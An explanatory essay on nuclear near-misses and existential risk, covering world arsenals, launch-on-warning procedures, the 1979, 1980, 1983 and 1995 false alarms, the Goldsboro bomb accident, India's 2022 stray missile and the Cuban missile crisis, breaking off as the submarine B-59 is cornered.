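# Nuclear near-misses, the norm against nuclear use, and existential risk

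## Background: nuclear forces, deterrence and existential risk

A nuclear near-miss, or close call, is an incident that could have led to a nuclear explosion or a nuclear war but did not. The term covers false warnings of attack, accidents with live weapons, and crises in which leaders came near to ordering nuclear strikes. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since. Scholars disagree about why. Some credit deterrence and sound safeguards. Others credit a norm of non-use, the shared expectation that states will not use these weapons in war. Those who speak of a "nuclear taboo" hold that people feel such use to be wrong in itself. Still others think luck was a large part of the reason. The answer matters for how long the record is likely to last, and for the long-run survival of civilisation,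 since a large enough nuclear war might do damage that humanity could never repair.

Eighty-one years without nuclear use is strong evidence only against a high annual risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of use were the same every year. If it were 1 in 1,000, the probability of 81 years without use would be about 92 per cent. At 1 in 100 it would be 44 per cent, at 1 in 50 about 19 per cent, and at 1 in 20 under 2 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with either good safeguards or moderate luck, but the future risk differs greatly between the two. The chance of at least one use over the next century is roughly 10 per cent at an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 and 63 per cent at 1 in 100. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, points out that even a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up over the long term. Over a thousand years it comes to 63 per cent. The actual risk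 was never constant, and the number of years without use cannot settle how large it is, so the weapons, the incidents and the restraints also need to be examined.

### The weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates their holdings as of January 2026 using three counts. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes warheads in storage, which would need some preparation before use. The total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

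| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These are estimates, and they have become harder to check since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian forces, expired in February 2026. The small deployed figures for China and India are especially uncertain. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, while the usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in a year.

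The danger of a mistaken launch depends more on how many warheads are on high alert than on how many exist. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert, all on ballistic missiles and nearly all Russian or American.

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. The most common warhead in the US stockpile yields 90 kilotons, the largest on US submarines yields 455, and some Russian land-based missiles carry a single 800-kiloton warhead. The radius of a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so the damaged area grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. A 90-kiloton warhead has six times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb but damages a little over three times the area by blast, and an 800-kiloton warhead damages about fourteen times the area. Heat carries further than blast as yields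 rise, and the area a weapon can set on fire grows more nearly in proportion to its yield.

The number of warheads adds as much to an arsenal's destructive power as their yield does. A US missile submarine carries up to twenty missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, so one submarine can carry eighty to a hundred warheads, most of them several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Some modern weapons are smaller. One US submarine warhead yields 8 kilotons, and the newest US bomb in Europe has settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons.

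### Deterrence and the fear of losing the weapons

The usual justification for these forces is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. The threat works only if the attacker believes that its victim could still respond after a nuclear attack. This second-strike capability depends on what would survive, which may have little to do with the size of the arsenal. Submarines are the standard way to provide it, since an enemy cannot easily find them. The United Kingdom relies on them entirely and always keeps one at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard.

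Missiles in silos are vulnerable because the enemy knows where they are. A counterforce attack, which targets nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than cities, might destroy most of them. One remedy is launch on warning, which means firing the missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warheads land. A leader must then act on satellite and radar data before any explosion has confirmed the attack. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls launch on warning the riskiest option for that reason.

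*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares launch procedures in all nine nuclear-armed states. It describes the general tension behind this choice as the "always/never" dilemma, a phrase from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Governments want their weapons always to fire on a proper order, even during a surprise attack, and never to fire without one. Procedures that serve the first aim, such as delegating authority or shortening the chain of command, tend to make the second harder to achieve. Each state has set its own balance between the two aims and changed it over time.

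### The launch order and its time limit

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody's consent. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs how warning of an incoming attack would reach the president, partly from interviews with former officials. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and send data to warning crews in Colorado and Nebraska and to a command centre in the Pentagon, where officers judge how confident they are that the attack is real. Increasingly senior officials then join a conference call. If the threat still looks serious, the president joins too, possibly within minutes of the launch. Ground radars check the satellite data by a different physical method, but they may not detect a long-range missile until about ten minutes into its flight.

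A military aide who is always close to the president carries the "football", a briefcase containing a simplified menu of strike options. The president can choose one, ask for something else, or wait. To order a strike, the president reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit", which proves the caller's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon centre can turn the order into a coded message of about 150 characters and send it to the forces within a minute. Land-based missiles could leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive the message, and submarine missiles could launch after about 15. Five crews of two officers control each group of fifty land-based missiles, and two crews could launch all fifty even if the other three refused. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

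The flight time of incoming missiles limits how long a US president has to decide whether to launch before they land. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the US coast perhaps half that. Detection, assessment, transmission and launch must also fit into that time, so analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and wondered how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

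This limit applies only if a president wants to fire before the warheads land. US submarines would probably survive an attack, so a president could wait and retaliate afterwards. There is also no deadline if the president starts the process when no attack is under way, and officers would then have time to ask what was going on. Officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

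Critics argue that the United States should give up the option of prompt launch because it could allow a false alarm, in which a warning system reports an attack that is not happening, to cause a war. Without the option, they say, leaders would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that having the option does not oblige anyone to use it, that a president today would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack, and that an enemy has less reason to attack if it cannot count on destroying US missiles in their silos. The second of these points seems to depend heavily on political conditions, since an ambiguous signal is harder to dismiss during a war between nuclear-armed states than at a quiet time.

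Less is known about Russia, and much of what specialists describe goes back to Soviet practice. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, sets out the likely steps. Once the General Staff has validated an alarm, its duty officer arranges a conference call, probably with the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they use briefcase terminals called Cheget to send a preliminary command. In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command makes them able to but does not itself launch anything. Soviet leaders would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on their own soil, before giving the launch order. In case those explosions killed them, the preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch under set conditions,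 using rockets that transmit launch orders in flight (the Perimeter system).

Soviet planners had considered launch on warning and rejected it. US missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most silos, and the Soviet Union had no forward radars to give its leaders useful extra minutes of warning. It could also retaliate after heavy losses. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15 percent of mobile launchers are assumed to survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

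Russia's present position is less clear. In its 2020 doctrine, it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and in 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other "air and space attack means". Podvig takes this to permit launch on warning but doubts that Russia prefers it, since the old reasons for waiting still hold. Postol (2024) estimates that the unavoidable steps in a launch on warning would take 7 to 13 minutes, from when attacking missiles rise into the radars' view to when Russian missiles are safely clear of their silos. This includes one to three minutes for the leaders' conference. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities*, an account of the October 2025 exercise in which Russian forces rehearsed the authorisation procedure, gives 15 to 20 minutes for passing codes down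 the chain, but it cites a newspaper from December 1991. Postol's estimate is the better guide to how long a launch on warning would take, but it does not show what Russia would do.

Specialists also disagree on whether anyone in Moscow could stop the president. Ven Bruusgaard (2022), in *Understanding Putin's Nuclear Decision-Making*, notes that according to most reporting, an order requires at least two of the three briefcases, which would make the Russian system more restrictive than the American one. Korda (2020), in *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, finds it more likely that the other two only pass on the president's order, because neither the constitution nor the doctrine gives their holders any say. The public evidence does not settle the question. Even if Korda is right, the holders would still have to act to pass on the order, so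 they could hesitate whatever their legal authority.

Other states may be preparing to launch more quickly. China long kept its warheads apart from its missiles, but the US Department of Defense believes that China is now developing the ability to fire before incoming warheads explode. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China still declares that it would never use nuclear weapons first.

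### Four levels of severity

People use "nuclear war" for events that differ enormously in scale, and they often argue about one of these events but draw a conclusion about another.

The smallest is a single nuclear explosion, such as from a weapon accident or a terrorist bomb. In open country it might kill few people, but the Hiroshima bomb killed somewhere between 70,000 and 140,000 by the end of 1945. Podvig judges that an accidental detonation would probably not lead to escalation in most cases. Bunn cautions that accidents are more likely to happen during a crisis, and more likely to escalate then.

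Limited nuclear use is the deliberate firing of one or a few nuclear weapons, usually of low yield, by a state that intends to stop short of all-out war, though the other side may escalate anyway. "Low yield" is relative, since the 8-kiloton US warhead has about half the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

A nuclear war that killed tens of millions of people would take many warheads on or near cities. The nearest precedent for that number of deaths is the Second World War, which killed about 70 million people, but much more slowly. The toll could go far higher if smoke from burning cities cooled the climate and ruined harvests, the effect known as nuclear winter.

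An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Even a terrible war could fall far short of this. If a war and its aftermath killed nine people in ten, more than 800 million would remain, about as many as were alive in the middle of the eighteenth century. Judging whether they could rebuild requires different evidence from judging whether the war would happen.

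### From incident to existential catastrophe

Bunn describes the path to nuclear use as a series of steps, from peace to crisis, crisis to conflict, and conflict to use, and argues for reducing the risk at each one. The path to an existential catastrophe is longer. An incident or crisis has to lead someone to decide to use a nuclear weapon, that use has to escalate into a large war, the war has to have global effects, chiefly on climate and food, and the survivors have to fail to recover.

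A sane leader could decide to use nuclear weapons. Bunn lists motives that leaders have planned around or considered before: to pre-empt an attack they think is coming, to stop a rival from gaining dangerous capabilities, to save the state or an ally, to win something important, to coerce, or to fire weapons that the enemy would otherwise destroy. The decision could also rest on bad information. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Korda warns that leaders of authoritarian states may not receive accurate data in a nuclear crisis.

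The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened. In an invented example, a serious incident or crisis occurs once in ten years, 1 in 20 of these leads to nuclear use, 1 use in 5 grows into a large war, half of large wars have severe global effects, and civilisation fails to recover from 1 in 50 of those. The yearly risk of a large war is then 1 in 1,000, and that of an existential catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. If the probability of the second link doubled, perhaps because the norm of non-use had weakened, both figures would double. If recovery were certain, the existential risk would be zero however likely the earlier links were, though a war could still kill hundreds of millions. Judging how much a change in one link affects existential risk therefore requires estimates for the others.

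The links are not independent, which makes the overall risk harder to calculate. Hostility between two nuclear-armed states can make crises more frequent, leaders readier to fire and wars harder to stop. If it raised each of those three links by half, their product would more than triple. Some routes also skip a stage. A leader who believes a false warning of a massive attack may well respond with a massive strike, leaving no limited phase in which anyone could stop the war.

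## False alarms and weapon accidents

A false alarm can start a war only if it gets past every check between the sensors and a national leader. In the four best-known cases, two in the United States and two in Moscow, nobody ordered a launch, though accounts disagree about how far up the chain of command the alarm went and what stopped it. Those checks don't apply to accidents with the weapons themselves, which could cause an explosion without any leader's decision. Only the weapon's safety devices and its handlers' care prevent one.

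### How a warning travels

After investigating a run of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American warning chain in detail in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They explain that the system compared each infrared signal from the satellites with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar in the infrared, so a sensor sensitive enough to detect every launch will also report many harmless events.

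In 1980, ground radars provided the independent check. Coastal radars would have detected a submarine-launched missile within minutes of launch, and northern radars would have detected a land-based missile several minutes later.

The data went to four command posts: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon command centre; and a backup site in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three. Officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with direct data from some sensors.

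If the data looked ambiguous or threatening, the posts conferred in up to three stages. First, duty officers held a missile display conference, which ended when NORAD's commander judged whether a threat existed. If one seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces took first steps to protect themselves. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

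Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over eighteen months:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers thus evaluated a possible threat about every five days in 1979 and more than twice a week in early 1980. Few of these events were malfunctions. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the defence secretary told President Carter that duty officers also had to assess some 50 to 60 Soviet test launches, most of which they quickly dismissed because the missiles were heading elsewhere. False messages from faulty computers or communications equipment were much rarer. NORAD spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

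Each of the four threat assessment conferences had a different cause. On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar registered a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said afterwards that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four real missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the projected area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A simulated attack and a failed chip caused the other two conferences, which became the best-known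 American false alarms.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

At 10:50 on a Friday morning, Washington time, a test scenario of a Soviet missile attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays. The system automatically relayed the warning to command centres elsewhere in the United States, Canada and Britain. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a top-secret report in which Brown described the incident to Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and its staff could not immediately tell that they were fictitious. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

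The sensors had been working normally throughout. Within a minute, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon saw that the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no missiles. The crew of the Fylingdales radar station in Britain also had clear screens and, according to letters from the Ministry of Defence (1979), knew that NORAD had just been running an exercise. The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then, ten fighters had taken off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him on board.

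Accounts disagree on how seriously NORAD took the warning. The National Security Archive's introduction to later declassified documents says that 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That number may be compatible with Brown's, since he counted only submarine missiles, but the timing conflicts with his account. Brown wrote soon after the event for a president who could have checked the details, though he also had reason to make his department's system look good.

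Retellings also differ on whether the alarm reached the nuclear forces. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews ran to their aircraft. Brown's report, which is the better evidence on this point, states that commanders did not activate any nuclear-armed aircraft or order a higher alert for any nuclear force. Later writers may have confused this incident with the false alarms of June 1980, when bomber crews did man their aircraft.

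According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software for testing NORAD's computers somehow crossed into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. The usual explanation, that someone loaded the wrong tape, is therefore too simple. Brown assured Carter that it could not happen again, because nobody would again connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data entered the live system on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes one case to a computer that treated a simulated target as real and the other to an operator in Australia who put a switch in the wrong position. No forces reacted. The new rule had prepared people to recognise test data, and NORAD had given all users 72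 hours' notice of the second test.

### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent integrated circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

According to Hart and Goldwater, at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack but could not see what its own equipment was sending out. The screens at Strategic Air Command cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, screens at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched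 missiles.

Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and each post was seeing something different. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. As part of the standard procedure, the conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. The episode lasted about half an hour, according to the times in *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper.

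Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared on the other posts' screens. Bomber crews started their engines again. This time the officers' conference lasted two minutes, and the president's airborne command post, which had taxied into position on 3 June, did not move.

A well-known story about Brzezinski probably belongs to the first of these nights. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979,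 but that alarm came in the middle of the morning. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the call. The figure of 2,200 also fits a fault that inserted 2s among zeros. If the later date is right, Brzezinski was about to call the president about a warning that the command posts had rejected within minutes.

NORAD changed the line-checking message and installed a display of what it was transmitting. Strategic Air Command required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews. Brzezinski's note to Carter, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1980), described a permanent secure telephone link between the centres so that officers could overrule a false computer warning faster. These were sensible repairs to one weakness, but congressional auditors at the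 GAO found in 1985 that false events at NORAD had not stopped.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because officers had correctly judged the computer warnings to be false. They were less sure that the same officers could have recognised a real attack if erroneous data had preceded it. Critics thought the official view too reassuring. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued that the same fault could have had worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that blaming a cheap chip drew attention away from the design of the command system. There was also a danger that American aircraft taking off to escape a non-existent attack would alarm officers in Moscow and start a chain reaction. When journalists asked about this in 1980, a US defence official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good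 as American ones.

War planners had made false alarms more dangerous by adding an option to launch missiles while under attack. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, thought this weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Odom had objected to the option inside the White House in autumn 1979. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that US missiles were under attack.

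In both American cases, the sensors gave correct readings and the error arose in the computers and communications links, so anyone who checked the sensors could find it. The Soviet alarm of 1983 came from the sensors themselves.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union had formally accepted its warning satellites into service only nine months earlier. That night a computer at their command centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later, which raised the warning to "missile attack". The crew on duty checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm any launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

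His other reasons were that he doubted the United States would attack without warning, or with only a handful of missiles, and that he did not yet trust the new system. An official commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes the alarm to reflected sunlight that looked like the flames of a few missiles. It estimates that this alarm, like the other three, probably lasted less than ten minutes.

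Podvig disputes the popular account that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war by refusing to pass the warning on. The first alarm had apparently gone up the whole chain to the General Staff automatically, before Petrov gave his assessment. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that officers there were ready to believe this one or were considering acting on it. Even if they had acted, their most serious step would have been to issue the preliminary command. Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, and none would have occurred.

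An earlier incident supports this reading. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show the system to a visiting party official. The radar site reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Air defence officers cancelled it only about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed, but nobody had started the launch procedure. In another case from the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and staff at all but one recognised it as a mistake.

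Podvig's case is persuasive on the procedure but less conclusive on what frightened people might have done. The Soviet record is incomplete, so the lack of evidence that the General Staff took the alarm seriously does not prove that it dismissed it. The system could technically launch on warning, though the procedure discouraged it. The alarm also came in an unusually tense autumn, weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. If Petrov had reported that the attack was real, other officers would have had one less reason to doubt it, but they would most likely still have rejected the alarm.

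Podvig also credits the equipment's poor quality, because operators who knew the system often failed were slow to believe it. A more reliable system should produce fewer false alarms, but its operators may be more likely to believe those that occur.

### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

In the fourth case the sensor detected a real rocket. At 06:24 GMT a Black Brant XII research rocket left the Andøya range in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, within view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from the range. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar crew. The warning system apparently raised an alarm, and word of the launch reached a command centre in Moscow.

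The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident to confer with military leaders. Many retellings describe this as the closest any leader has come to ordering a nuclear launch because of a false alarm. Podvig thinks Yeltsin probably did not use the briefcase during the incident. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that the briefcases were used on 25 January, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin a day later. A Russian news agency initially reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, but Russia had none in the region, and the agency withdrew the story about an hour later.

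If Yeltsin did open the briefcase, he was still at least two steps from a launch. No account claims that he and the military leadership gave even the preliminary command. Satellites also showed no sign of a mass launch, which, according to PBS's comparison of the four alarms, settled every case except 1983. It remains unclear who concluded in 1995 that there was no attack, and how quickly. Norway has since changed how it notifies Russia.

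### Accidents with the weapons

Conferences and chains of command do not protect against a bomb falling out of an aircraft. In the early 1960s the United States kept some bombers in the air with live hydrogen bombs, so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of these aircraft, a B-52, leaked fuel and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. Two bombs fell from it, each with a yield of 3.8 megatons according to most accounts, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

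In a deliberate attack, the crew would first have moved a cockpit-controlled switch in the bomb from "safe" to "arm". As the bomb left the aircraft, rods would have pulled out of it and started a generator and a timer, a parachute would have slowed its fall, and high-voltage batteries would have supplied the power to fire it. When the aircraft broke up, one of the two bombs went through much of this sequence. The rods came out, the timer ran, the parachute opened, and the bomb came to rest upright with its parachute in a tree. The switch was still on "safe", which kept the high-voltage batteries from activating.

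Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, reviewed the accident in 1969. He judged that three of the bomb's four safety devices had given no protection, which left only a low-voltage switch to prevent a nuclear explosion. He thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have sent current down the arming line and set off the bomb's nuclear explosion. The switch worked as designed, but Jones objected that so much had depended on it and concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

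The other bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb smashed into a muddy field. Later analysis at Sandia suggests that it was further from exploding than the first, although some writers have concluded the opposite because the recovery team found its switch pointing to "arm". The impact had turned the indicator and damaged the contacts the bomb needed to fire, and the timer had not finished its run because there was no parachute to slow the fall.

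The United States ended routine flights with live bombs in 1968, after another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland. That year it also set a much stricter standard for new weapons: the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion should be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire.

The United States kept armed bombers in the air so that some would survive a surprise attack, but this exposed live bombs to ordinary aircraft crashes. The Soviet Union avoided this kind of accident by never keeping armed bombers in the air. Its worst known accidents happened at sea. Podvig counts three submarines lost with 25 nuclear weapons aboard. In 1977 a missile caught fire and exploded while a crew was loading it onto a submarine in Kamchatka, and its warhead landed in the water undamaged.

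An accidental explosion could also be mistaken for an attack. If it had happened on Soviet soil during a crisis, it would have looked exactly like the confirmation of an attack that leaders were waiting for. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single explosion, presumably because they would have assumed it was an accident.

A missile fired by mistake puts the other side in a similar position. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile, which analysts identified as a BrahMos, into Pakistan. It carried no live warhead. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile for its whole flight of nearly seven minutes, more than half of it inside Pakistani airspace, until it came down near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres from the border. The missile damaged property but killed nobody.

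Pakistani officers had only a few minutes to judge a supersonic missile from a nuclear-armed rival, and they could not see what it carried. A less alarming interpretation was easier because the missile was alone, it was not heading for an obvious military target, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Some press reports claimed that Pakistan prepared to fire back a similar missile but held off because the launch looked like a mistake, but those reports relied on anonymous sources.

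India did not alert Pakistan at once. It acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, an Indian inquiry found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them. Pakistan had asked for a joint investigation, but India refused.

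## The Cuban missile crisis and the war scare of 1983

India's stray missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, when the two countries were not in a crisis. In a crisis, officers have more reason to expect an attack, and governments ready their weapons for use and give more people control of them. A war can then start with an act that neither side's leader ordered or wanted. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-documented example. NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 is harder to judge because historians disagree about whether anyone in Moscow thought there was a crisis.

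### October 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly began sending nuclear missiles to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. He wanted to deter an American invasion of the island and to offset a large US lead in long-range missiles. The United States already had nuclear missiles in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
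| 14 October | An American U-2 spy plane photographs missile sites in Cuba; President John F. Kennedy hears of them on 16 October |
| 22 October | Kennedy reveals the missiles on television and announces a naval blockade, which he calls a "quarantine" |
| 24 October | The blockade takes effect, and US Strategic Air Command goes to one step below readiness for nuclear war |
| 26 October | Khrushchev privately offers to withdraw the missiles if the United States promises not to invade Cuba |
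| 27 October | Khrushchev publicly adds a demand that US missiles leave Turkey |
| 28 October | Khrushchev announces that he will withdraw the missiles |

Neither leader wanted a war. Kennedy chose the blockade over the air strikes that his military chiefs favoured, and Khrushchev ordered ships carrying weapons to turn back before they reached it. Several of the most dangerous moments came from actions the two men had not ordered or did not know about, and three of these moments happened on Saturday 27 October.

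### Weapons and aircraft beyond the leaders' control

US intelligence had found the long-range missiles but missed much of the force protecting them. More than 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate. They had almost a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range cruise missiles, battlefield rockets and bombs, tactical weapons that they could have used against a landing. American aircraft photographed one of the rocket launchers, but it could also fire conventional warheads, and American officials did not know that nuclear ones had arrived. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were recommending air strikes followed by an invasion. Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the crisis, learned of the tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992. He thought that if Soviet troops had used them on an American landing force, the United States would have replied with nuclear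 weapons.

It's unclear whether the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, would have used his battlefield nuclear weapons. According to General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, Khrushchev at first told Pliyev that he could fire the battlefield rockets at an invasion force if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence ministry drafted a written order giving him this authority, but the minister never signed it. On 22 October Moscow told Pliyev to resist an attack without nuclear weapons, and on 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, it repeated that he needed its permission to use them. But the weapons apparently had no locks that required a code from Moscow, so Khrushchev's control depended on officers obeying that order while under attack.

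Moscow could not fully rely on its officers in Cuba to wait for orders. On the morning of 27 October, two of Pliyev's generals failed to reach him and ordered a U-2 shot down without Moscow's approval. The anti-aircraft missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. In Washington, the attack looked like a deliberate escalation. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier that the United States would destroy an anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was lost, and some now wanted to do so, but Kennedy decided to wait.

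The same day, another U-2 strayed deep into Soviet airspace over Siberia. Its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had flown from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests, and the northern lights had kept him from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Scott Sagan later found that the American fighters were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the raised alert. The Soviet fighters never reached Maultsby, and two of the American fighters escorted him back to Alaska. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

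### The submarine B-59

On 1 October four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba, each carrying one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The US Navy hunted them without knowing about the nuclear torpedoes. American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal a submarine to surface and identify itself. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the procedure, but the crews apparently never received it. On 27 October American ships and aircraft cornered one of the submarines, B-59.

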